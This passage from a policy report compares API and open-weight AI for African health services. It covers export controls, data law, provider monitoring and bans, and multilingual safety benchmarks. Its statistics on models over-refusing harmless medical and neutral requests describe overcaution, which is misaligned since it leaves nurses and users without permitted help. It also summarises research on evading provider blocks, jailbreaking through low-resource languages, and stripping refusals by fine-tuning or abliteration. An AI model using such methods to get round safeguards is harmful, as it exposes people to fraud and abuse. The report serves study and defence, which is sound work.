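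A charity's app might work in Rwanda and Uganda but lose access to its model when the charity opens a clinic in eastern Congo. Routing requests through an office in Kampala may work technically, but it could break the provider's terms and lead the provider to close the charity's account, which would cut off the Ugandan clinics too.

Access to open weights is much harder to cut off than API access. Once a model is public, a health worker in Addis Ababa can get a copy of the file from a colleague on a memory stick. Hosted open-weight models help less because the hosting company, like an API provider, must obey its own country's sanctions and chooses where to do business.

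### What a download secures

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Open weights therefore come as close as any available option to guaranteeing that a clinic keeps access to a model it already has.

Companies quickly used the June shutdown to advertise alternatives. The day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model free of the risk of export controls. Lawfare treats all three as responses to the order. That is plausible for the marketing, but a city government could not have built a model in two days, so the order could at most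 have affected when Rio published it.

Downloading a model's weights does not guarantee access to the next version. This matters to governments as well as clinics, because many national AI projects build on another developer's model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both. More than half therefore depended at least partly on another developer's decision to publish its weights.

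A clinic can keep using an old model for years, and a health service can add new treatment guidelines to the prompt, but neither can make a small old model reason as well as a new one. If developers stopped publishing model weights, a clinic would keep its assistant but slowly fall behind clinics that could pay for an API.

### China's draft export controls

Many of the open models that African developers use come from China, so the Chinese government has the most obvious opportunity to withhold the next release. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, perhaps by ending public releases. Nine days later, in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. The Wire China's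 *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) predicts that these two aims will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (October 1, 2026) predicts that the most powerful Chinese models will not remain free to download.

On October 16, the Chinese government published a proposal to add 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The commerce ministry described the change as routine and aimed at no particular country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of China's competition with the United States.

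How much China's draft export controls affect a user depends on whether they use a model through an API or open weights. The details below come from Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

| Way of using a Chinese model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a small model on a phone or similar device | Outside the controls |
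| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| From weights that a developer publishes in future | Possibly covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| On a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Possibly covered, with easier rules |
| As a large model installed on a foreign customer's servers | May need permission |

China's draft is almost the reverse of the US order. The Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, whereas China's draft covers transfers of the technology but not remote use. Judging by these two measures, people who use American APIs are more at risk from US restrictions, while people waiting for new Chinese weights are more at risk from Chinese ones.

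The government published the proposal as a draft, and the ministries took comments until November 15. On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. But one part took effect immediately. Since October 16, exporters of any technology on the draft list have had to register with the commerce ministry, even for exports already under way. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes from this that the government wants to oversee exports more than it wants to end them.

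The developers' registrations support that reading for now. But a government that records each release can more easily refuse one later, and automatic licences last only as long as the government chooses to grant them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, makes the same point about Beijing's ability to shut off the supply.

Small clinics may be at less risk than this suggests. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that China will let developers release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. Models that fit on a laptop or phone would almost certainly count as basic. A ministry that wants to run something as strong as Kimi K3 on its own servers would be at greater risk.

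### The American debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. Within a day of the announcement, K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for building web pages. By early September, the Trump administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, making American companies legally liable for hosting Chinese models, or imposing sanctions (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

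None of these would remove K3 from a computer that already had it, and Sharma doubts that the government could lawfully ban the download even within the United States. The restrictions Congress has passed apply to the government's own purchases. For example, a defence law from December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

Liability for hosting would matter most to low-income users. Together AI and DigitalOcean, which host DeepSeek's models, are American companies. If they faced lawsuits, they would probably drop Chinese models for all their customers. A clinic in Kampala could then lose access to a Chinese model because of an American rule, even though it had chosen an open model to avoid that kind of dependence. The clinic could look for a host in another country, but it might pay more because fewer companies would be competing.

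Over 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider, but admits that a developer can't control weights after release. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them, so both would lose business if the government restricted hosting. Their argument about lock-in is still correct, though limited.

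K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer the model, so the company keeps some influence over who competes with its own API. According to Sharma, Moonshot's income from that API has reportedly tripled since the release. A ministry that ran K3 only for its own clinics would probably not count as a large hosting business, but a national cloud company that sold access across a region might.

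Meta's licence for Llama also has a restrictive commercial clause, while GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions. "Open weights" means that people can download a model, but what they may do with it depends on the licence. An organisation that expects to move its service between hosts should read the licence before choosing a model.

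### Free weights and what surrounds them

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks both sides in Washington pay too much attention to the weights. The weights are free and the user can keep them forever, so they do give a country some control. But a large model also needs chips, data centres and engineers, and Chinese companies increasingly offer these as a package. Engineers learn the tools that come with the package, and developers build local versions on the same family of models. Each new project makes it harder to switch suppliers. When the country wants a better model, it goes back to the same supplier, which can by then set the terms.

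She bases this on the history of telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, without asking the government to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the contracts were enormous and ZTE had faced no competing bids, so the government had little bargaining power left. It split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Leaving Chinese suppliers was also expensive for the United States, where the approved cost of removing their equipment from rural networks grew to $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished after six years.

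Sharma's main example from AI is Malaysia, an upper-middle-income country. In 2025 its government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under US pressure. The case supports her claim that owning a copy of the weights does not make a whole system independent. It is weaker evidence that the weights create dependence on China, because the pressure came from the US and Malaysia could have run the same model on American chips.

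Sharma's other evidence is about what may happen later. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, though American companies run similar programmes. DeepSeek has released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on their chips on release day. If future models ran well only on Chinese hardware, a ministry that chose one would in effect need Chinese chips as well.

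The counterargument is that users can switch between open-weight models, unlike telephone masts. Sharma largely accepts this for now. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that can retrain on an American model within a few months is, in her words, "a shopper". Developers in Southeast Asia deliberately use both Chinese and American base models. In Africa, Sunbird AI has switched from Qwen to Gemma for newer work. The computing needed for such a switch is cheap.

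For a health service, the harder part of switching models is testing the new one. It may give good advice about malaria and bad advice about pregnancy, and the service has to check this before patients rely on it. API users have to do this testing too. A clinic that has spent a year adjusting its instructions to suit GPT-4o can't assume they will work with Claude, and it can't move a model fine-tuned through an API to another provider. Sharma criticises American companies for selling closed products that create this kind of dependence, and notes that African sovereign AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants.

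Her argument applies best to a national data centre, where a ministry spends millions on chips and trains staff to run them. It hardly applies to Aletheia, which needs only an ordinary laptop. If Soroti University wanted to stop using Qwen, it could fine-tune another small model on the same examples.

Sharma also says that dependence on Chinese models would become real if local versions, software and trained engineers accumulated around them faster than countries could move these to other models, and if developers stopped mixing Chinese and American base models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) similarly urge governments to study how people use these models before acting. Researchers could track this by recording which base models public projects use, how often they switch and what switching costs.

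### Where the data goes

Users' questions go wherever the software sends them, so running a Chinese model does not in itself send anything to China. For privacy, the location and owner of the computer that runs the model matter more than the country where the model was trained.

| Route | Where the question goes | Whose law can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's app or API | The provider's data centre | The patient's country, the provider's and the data centre's |
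| Hosted open-weight model | The host's data centre | The patient's country, the host's and the data centre's |
| Local server | A computer in the clinic or ministry | Mainly the patient's country |
| Phone | The health worker's phone | Mainly the patient's country |

Storing data inside a country's borders, as many governments ask companies to do, does not always protect it from foreign authorities. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or other legal order can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. They could therefore demand Kenyan records held in a Nairobi data centre if an American company ran it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and DeepSeek's own service stores users' data in China. A clinic that uses DeepSeek's model through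 Together AI in North America avoids sending its questions to a Chinese company, but those questions then come under American law.

Private lawsuits can also affect people who have nothing to do with them. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API records it would otherwise have deleted, as part of The New York Times's copyright suit against the company. The requirement lasted until September. A nurse in Kampala who deleted a conversation that summer may have assumed it would soon be erased, but OpenAI could have been required to keep it.

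A company can hand over only the data it has kept, so how long it stores data matters as much as the law. Anthropic requires customers' data for Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days so it can study attempts to get around the safeguards, and admits that this has reduced customers' goodwill. Some hosts of open models store nothing. A clinic may therefore have to choose between a stronger model whose provider keeps its data and a weaker one whose host keeps none.

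The clinic's own country has rules too. Kenya and Uganda both passed data protection laws in 2019 that set conditions for sending personal data abroad. Rwanda's 2021 law also requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the regulator allows otherwise. A clinic has to follow these rules whichever company it uses, but a small regulator may struggle to enforce them against a company with no local office. If a host in California mishandled a Ugandan patient's record, the patient would have little practical way to use their rights under Ugandan law.

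The surest protection is to send less data. Removing names and contact details, as Penda Health does in Kenya, prevents most casual snooping, but a rare disease, an age and a village name can together identify somebody. Anonymity is harder to protect in voice services, because the recording itself can identify the speaker.

Running a model locally keeps patients' data from foreign companies but not from their own government. For a gay man in Uganda, where the law punishes some same-sex acts with death, the local police may be a greater danger than an American court. He might be safer using a foreign provider's model than one on a server run by the health ministry. A clinic's laptop is also much easier to steal than a machine in a guarded data centre, so any clinic that stores questions locally should encrypt the disk and delete old records.

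## What a provider can monitor and prevent through an API

Every request made through an API passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse some requests, including those from fraudsters and spies, and close the accounts that sent them. This also means that a clinic using a foreign company's API has to trust that company with its patients' questions.

### The controls in order

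An API customer must first open an account. The provider checks whether it serves the customer's country and may ask for a phone number, a payment card and sometimes an identity document. The customer then gets a key, a secret code that their software sends with each request. The provider uses the key to identify whom to bill and, if necessary, block.

Rate limits cap how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. They slow down anyone trying to generate thousands of scam messages, though a busy public service may also reach the limits.

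An input filter checks each request before it reaches the main model. The filter is usually a smaller model trained to sort requests into safe and unsafe. The provider can block an unsafe request or pass it to a weaker model. In June 2026, after a backlash over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A clinician needs to know when a weaker model has answered, because its answer can be worded just as confidently.

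If a request gets past the filter, the main model may still refuse it because of its safety training. Standing safety instructions in the prompt can also help. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's app, which includes such instructions, than through the API with no instructions. A charity that builds a service on the API therefore has to write its own safety instructions.

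An output filter then checks the answer, which can reveal a problem that the question did not.

Filters that judge one request at a time have a weakness. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests they block will be innocent:

innocent share of blocked requests = f(1 − h) ÷ [f(1 − h) + ch]

Suppose one API request in 1,000 is harmful, and a provider's filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. About 92% of the blocked requests will then be harmless. The provider can make fewer mistakes by looking at everything an account has done. One request for a friendly message in Indonesian means little, but 5,000 from the same account might point to a romance scam.

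According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators review suspicious activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve its defences. An improved filter protects every API user as soon as the company switches it on.

| Control | Through the developer's API | Once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | The developer decides who may use the model | Gone |
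| Rate limits | The developer sets them | Gone; only the user's hardware limits use |
| Input and output filters | Run on every request | Whoever runs the model can add them or leave them out |
| The model's own refusals | Present | Present at first, but further training can remove them |
| Review of usage patterns | The developer can see many requests together | The developer sees nothing |
| Suspension | The developer can close an account | Impossible |
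| Updates after an incident | Reach everyone | Reach only people who choose to install them |

Toh and Jain add that a developer can no longer investigate abuse of a downloaded copy or withdraw the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can apply all these controls to its own customers, but a customer it bans can use the same model through another host or run it on its own hardware.

### What providers have caught

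Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was nearly eight times the 1.45 million it closed in the previous six months, a figure quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign about account bans. The 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* lists 690,000 closures for the first half of 2025.

These totals are a poor measure of how much harm the company prevented. Fraudsters can open accounts in bulk, so thousands of bans may affect only a few people. The grounds for bans may also have changed. In 2025 Anthropic described its bans as enforcing its usage policy, but it now also lists breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. Some of the 11.4 million bans may be only for logging in from an unsupported country.

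Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for the user's apparent intent, the help the model gave and the possible damage. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They had also chosen accounts with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic used the results to update its filters. It also began blocking some requests in real time on its strongest models, and it lets security professionals apply for permission to do work that might otherwise look like an attack.

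OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks, its term for groups of accounts, since February 2024. Several networks ran scams from poorer countries or targeted people in them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network that posed as a dating agency to trick young men in Indonesia.

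Some of these investigations depended on other companies. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI then shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. WhatsApp could give OpenAI a lead because both companies ran services the group used. If the group had run a model on its own computer, WhatsApp could still have closed its chat accounts, but no AI company could have cut off its access to the model.

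OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks that probably operated from China. One wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but both groups evaded the block. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one Chinese dissident but produced plenty of other propaganda. OpenAI banned the accounts and found little sign that real people had engaged with the posts. The groups' evasion of the block suggests that such a restriction can be a bigger obstacle to an honest clinic, which will obey it, than to a state-backed group.

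Some attackers did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude throughout its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations. It stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account checks do little against a stolen key because the requests seem to come from a legitimate customer. Resold accounts, which have been used in recent cyberattacks, cause a similar problem.

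### What threat reports leave out

These reports show that providers can detect some misuse, including serious crime, and act on it. They can't show what share of misuse providers catch, because nobody can count the missed cases. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to pick ones that make their investigators look skilled and no reason to describe attacks they failed to notice. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found.

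It is also hard to tell how much a ban achieves. OpenAI found a Russian propaganda group using ChatGPT again after an earlier ban, apparently to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Losing one account might delay such a group by anywhere from a few hours to a month.

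OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers mostly used its models to do familiar things faster, without gaining new abilities. Anthropic (2025) called its own safeguards "generally effective" but acknowledged that criminals keep looking for ways around them. Both statements may be right, but outsiders can't check them because the companies' records are private. A provider could offer better evidence than another set of selected cases by letting an independent group simulate realistic misuse through ordinary accounts, without warning the provider's investigators, and publishing how much the investigators caught and how quickly.

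### Refusals in other languages

Developers have done most of their safety training and testing in English. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that GPT-4 was much more likely to comply with harmful requests translated into languages with little text online, such as Zulu. Newer models have closed much of that gap in some languages.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models with harmful requests in English and seven African languages. It sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers, where the model seemed not to understand. The table averages the results for six of the African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba.

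| Model | Weights | Refused in English | Refused in African languages | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 79.0% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 80.7% | 79.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 81.9% | 68.8% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
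| Qwen 3.5 27B | open | 90.7% | 77.3% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | open | 83.0% | 61.1% | 11.4% | 18.5% |

Across all the models, refusals fell from 78% in English to 63% in the African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Off-target answers accounted for most of the drop in refusals, rising from 6% to 20%. A model that can't follow a request for help with a crime gives the person asking little help, but that protection will disappear as models get better at the language. This may already have happened with Grok in Amharic. On one set of requests, Grok 4.3 gave about half as many off-target answers as the older Grok 3, but harmful answers rose from 13% with Grok 3 to 18% with Grok 4.3.

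The table probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because many of the requests were selected by filtering out those GPT-5.2 easily refused. But the automatic judge, GPT-4.1, may have missed some harmful answers. Its ratings matched those of native speakers on only 65% of a sample, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. When native speakers rated GPT-5.2's answers to 50 of the requests, they found 26% harmful.

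Other studies have found larger gaps, mostly in older or smaller models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed fairly safe in both. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four Nigerian languages. That test used only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunter. Its software also detected refusals by searching for English phrases, so it could have counted a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

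Open-weight models have the same problem. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures gaps between English and Somali in several of them. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues describe how government institutes from Kenya and elsewhere tested two older open models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The models' non-English safety scores were within about 10% to 15% of their English scores. In Swahili, the models sometimes warned the user but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

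A newer test, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for a service choosing a cheap model today. It measured how well models handled safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and in English. GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of the cheap closed model in the cost examples above, scored 96.7 out of 100 for safety in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Gemma 4 E4B, an open model that can run on a good phone, scored 46.3 in the African languages and 82.2 in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring and may have been biased towards a model from its own family, though native speakers agreed with most of the judgements they checked. The difference is large enough that an API is probably the safer choice for a health service in Hausa or Igbo, even if nobody tampers with the open model.

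Adding a filter to the open model may not help much. Azime and colleagues tested specialised filters that anyone can download on requests that were about half safe and half unsafe, so guessing would score around 50%. Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or lower in the African languages. Some mostly missed harmful requests, while others flagged too many harmless ones. The researchers then trained their own filter with 270 million weights, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A filter that small could run beside an offline assistant, so a clinic could have this protection without an API.

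### Harmless questions that the controls block

A filter or model that refuses too much can leave a nurse without help, because medical questions about drug overdoses, sexual violence or pesticide poisoning can resemble requests for help with a crime.

When Azime and colleagues tried to use Claude Fable 5 to judge other models' replies, it failed or refused to judge 10.8% of the harmless items in African languages, compared with 3.4% in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol judged all of them in both. The Claude result comes from a few hundred items and an unusual task, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of a clinic's questions would go unanswered. But if a service sent 100,000 harmless questions a month and those rates did apply, about 3,400 would go unanswered if they were in English, and about 10,800 if they were in the African languages.

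Models can also refuse harmless requests more often in English than in some other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about groups of people in English and none in Swahili. The model may have reacted to particular English words instead of the meaning. Akinode and colleagues gave eight models harmless requests that deliberately resembled harmful ones, and the models refused an average of 48% in English and 33% in Yoruba. Yoruba speakers were still worse off, because the models gave off-target answers to another 38% of requests in Yoruba, compared with 13% in English.

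Providers are trying to reduce wrongful refusals without allowing more harm. Anthropic says Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. The two aims can still conflict. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Harms that providers don't recognise

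A model can fail to detect that a request is dangerous even when it processes the language well. Akinode and colleagues adapted harmful English requests to African settings, for example by replacing a general request about exam cheating with one about Uganda's national school exams. The share of harmful answers rose from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2 and from 3% to 23% for GPT-4o. The adapted requests were also more detailed, so the setting may not explain the whole increase. Better translation would not have solved the problem, because all the requests were in English.

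Azime and colleagues also asked models to sort requests into ten categories of harm, based partly on African experts' concerns. Claude Opus 5 scored as high as 85% on violations of intellectual property, a subject that American companies know well. No model scored above 33% on systemic risks or above 17% on ethical and moral risks. Native speakers almost always agreed on a request's category.

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that safeguards need to fit local threats, because general international rules often miss them. An API makes this easier in one way, because if a Kenyan group discovers a new kind of mobile-money scam, the provider can add it to a filter that covers every user. But the group has to persuade a foreign company to do the work for what may be a small market. With an open model, a local team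 can train its own filter but can't make anyone else use it.

### Identity checks and lost accounts

Anthropic says it asks some users for identification to help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and obey the law, according to a help page preserved in two versions in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. In 2026 it was introducing these checks for only a few uses. Making such checks routine across providers could exclude many people in low-income settings. The World Bank estimated a few years ago that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in Africa and South Asia. Others have a document that a foreign company's software can't read, or lack a bank card that works abroad.

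Identity checks apply to whoever holds the account, so a patient who texts a clinic's service doesn't need a passport. Students, independent developers and small charities are more likely to have trouble than a well-funded health programme, which can usually find someone with the right documents.

Thousands of patients may use a text service through a single API key. If one of them repeatedly asks for help with a crime, the provider might suspend the whole service. The service can reduce this risk by sending a scrambled identifier for each user, which lets the provider tell users apart without learning their names. It should also have a second provider ready in case of a mistaken ban.

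People who lose an account can appeal, but few appeals succeed. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). A year later, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. Most of the bans may have been correct, or the reviews may have been poor. The totals don't show which, or whether people in poor countries lose accounts unfairly more often than others. An outside auditor could find out by checking a random sample of bans and appeals from each region.

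### What monitoring exposes

A provider must be able to read what people send in order to investigate misuse. OpenAI's report on the two Chinese networks draws on their prompts and on work reports they had uploaded to ChatGPT. The same access could let an investigator read a clinic's notes if a filter wrongly flagged a question about poisoning as a threat. A woman in a country that forbids abortion may decide not to ask about one because a stranger might read her message.

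Governments can also request the data under the laws described earlier. Anthropic reports US national security orders only in broad ranges and after a year's delay. For 2024, it reported 0 to 99 orders targeting 0 to 99 accounts. Such orders were rare, but the company had far fewer users then. A patient in Malawi would probably never learn that an order had targeted her clinic's account.

Requests that a provider doesn't store are safer from all these readers, but that privacy may help fraudsters as well as clinics. A provider could offer this privacy only to organisations it has checked, though this again favours large hospitals over small charities.

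The people who gain most from monitoring may never use AI. The young men in Indonesia and the people whose identity records the hackers stole in North Africa had no say over which models the criminals used. Such attacks can be especially hard for poor countries to absorb. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica, a much richer country than Uganda or Malawi, about 2.4% of its annual income. A health ministry can keep patients' questions private by choosing an offline model for its clinics, but the country's citizens remain exposed to criminals who use unmonitored models.

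## How safety training is lost when weights are open

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the provider's account checks, filters and investigators. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which costs little to undo. A criminal can do this on purpose, but a developer who is teaching the model Luganda or Wolof can also undo some of it by accident.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a few harmful examples could make it comply with harmful requests, and that ordinary, harmless examples could also weaken its refusals. The same year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2, one of the strongest open models of the time, for less than $200.

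### Why refusals are easy to undo

A model picks up most of its knowledge in its original training, including knowledge that could help a criminal. Safety training comes later, uses far less text and mainly changes how the model begins its answer to a harmful request. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning a model for harm often only removes its refusals, because the model already has the knowledge. Adding knowledge is much harder. The AfriqueLLM project trained models on about 26 billion tokens and barely changed their general knowledge, but 1,600 examples can be enough to weaken refusals.

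In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,600 everyday requests with helpful answers, it offered a plan. When they instead gave it the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused.

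A model that stops refusing might have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it might still make the distinction internally without refusing. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple formula that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a request and sorts the request into harmful or harmless. They fitted probes to eight original models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions, measuring how far apart the two kinds of request were:

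separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) ÷ spread of the scores

The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less effect on how they answered. At the end of the user's request, the models kept 97% to 113% of the original separation between the two, including one model that answered 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer began, models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for models that still refused.

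A probe shows what information a model contains, but not whether the model uses it, so this result doesn't prove what caused the weaker refusals. But it fits a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single pattern in a model's internal numbers. Unlike API customers, people who have the weights can remove that pattern without fine-tuning, a technique called abliteration.

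### Removing refusals on purpose

Researchers used to test tampering in such different ways that nobody could compare their results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to eight billion weights against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

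Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a smaller test with just 64 harmful examples, where Qwen 3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

The limit on lost ability makes these scores more meaningful. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, Qwen 3 8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may comply with every request, but the instructions it gives would often be wrong.

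Safety training gave at most a small advantage after a model was tampered with. Qwen 3 models with the developer's later training were then slightly less harmful than those without it, but Llama 3 models with that training were more harmful than those without it. Both groups of Llama models refused about equally often after tampering, but those with the later training wrote better answers, including to harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

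A serious criminal may have little use for models this small. But clinics and schools may run them offline, where a model that has lost its refusals could hurt ordinary users, such as a pupil who asks a school's AI tutor about suicide.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

Schools and clinics are more likely to lose a model's safeguards by accident, while adapting it to their needs, than through sabotage. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on five harmless English datasets, three times each. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests it answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

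| Training data | Fine-tuned models with weakened refusals | Typical rise in harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3 of 21 | a few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | a few points at most |

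All three failures on maths problems came from one model, OLMo 2 13B. One plausible reason for the overall pattern is that a model trained on general instructions learns to answer whatever anyone asks, while a model trained on exam questions learns only to solve a particular kind of problem.

These runs used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the researchers instead fine-tuned all the weights of two models on the instruction datasets, the models answered 41% to 84% of the harmful requests, up from 3% or less before fine-tuning.

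The base model also matters. Gemma 3 12B's refusals weakened in four of 15 runs, and Qwen 3 32B's in nine. But Gemma answered more harmful requests to begin with (7%, against Qwen's 2%), and in the runs where refusals weakened, both models ended up answering roughly 13% to 24%. Results also vary by chance, since runs that differed only in their random starting conditions typically ended 5 percentage points apart, and in one case 26. A developer therefore can't assume a model is safe because another team got a good result with the same recipe.

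Projects that adapt models to local languages often train them on instructions, as Sunbird AI and Orange did, though most of Sunbird's examples were translations. The clinical examples used to train Aletheia, the Ugandan diagnosis assistant, look more like the exam questions that did little damage. Cao and colleagues tested only English data, and these projects also trained their models in other ways, so the results don't show that any of the three is unsafe, but they are a good reason to check.

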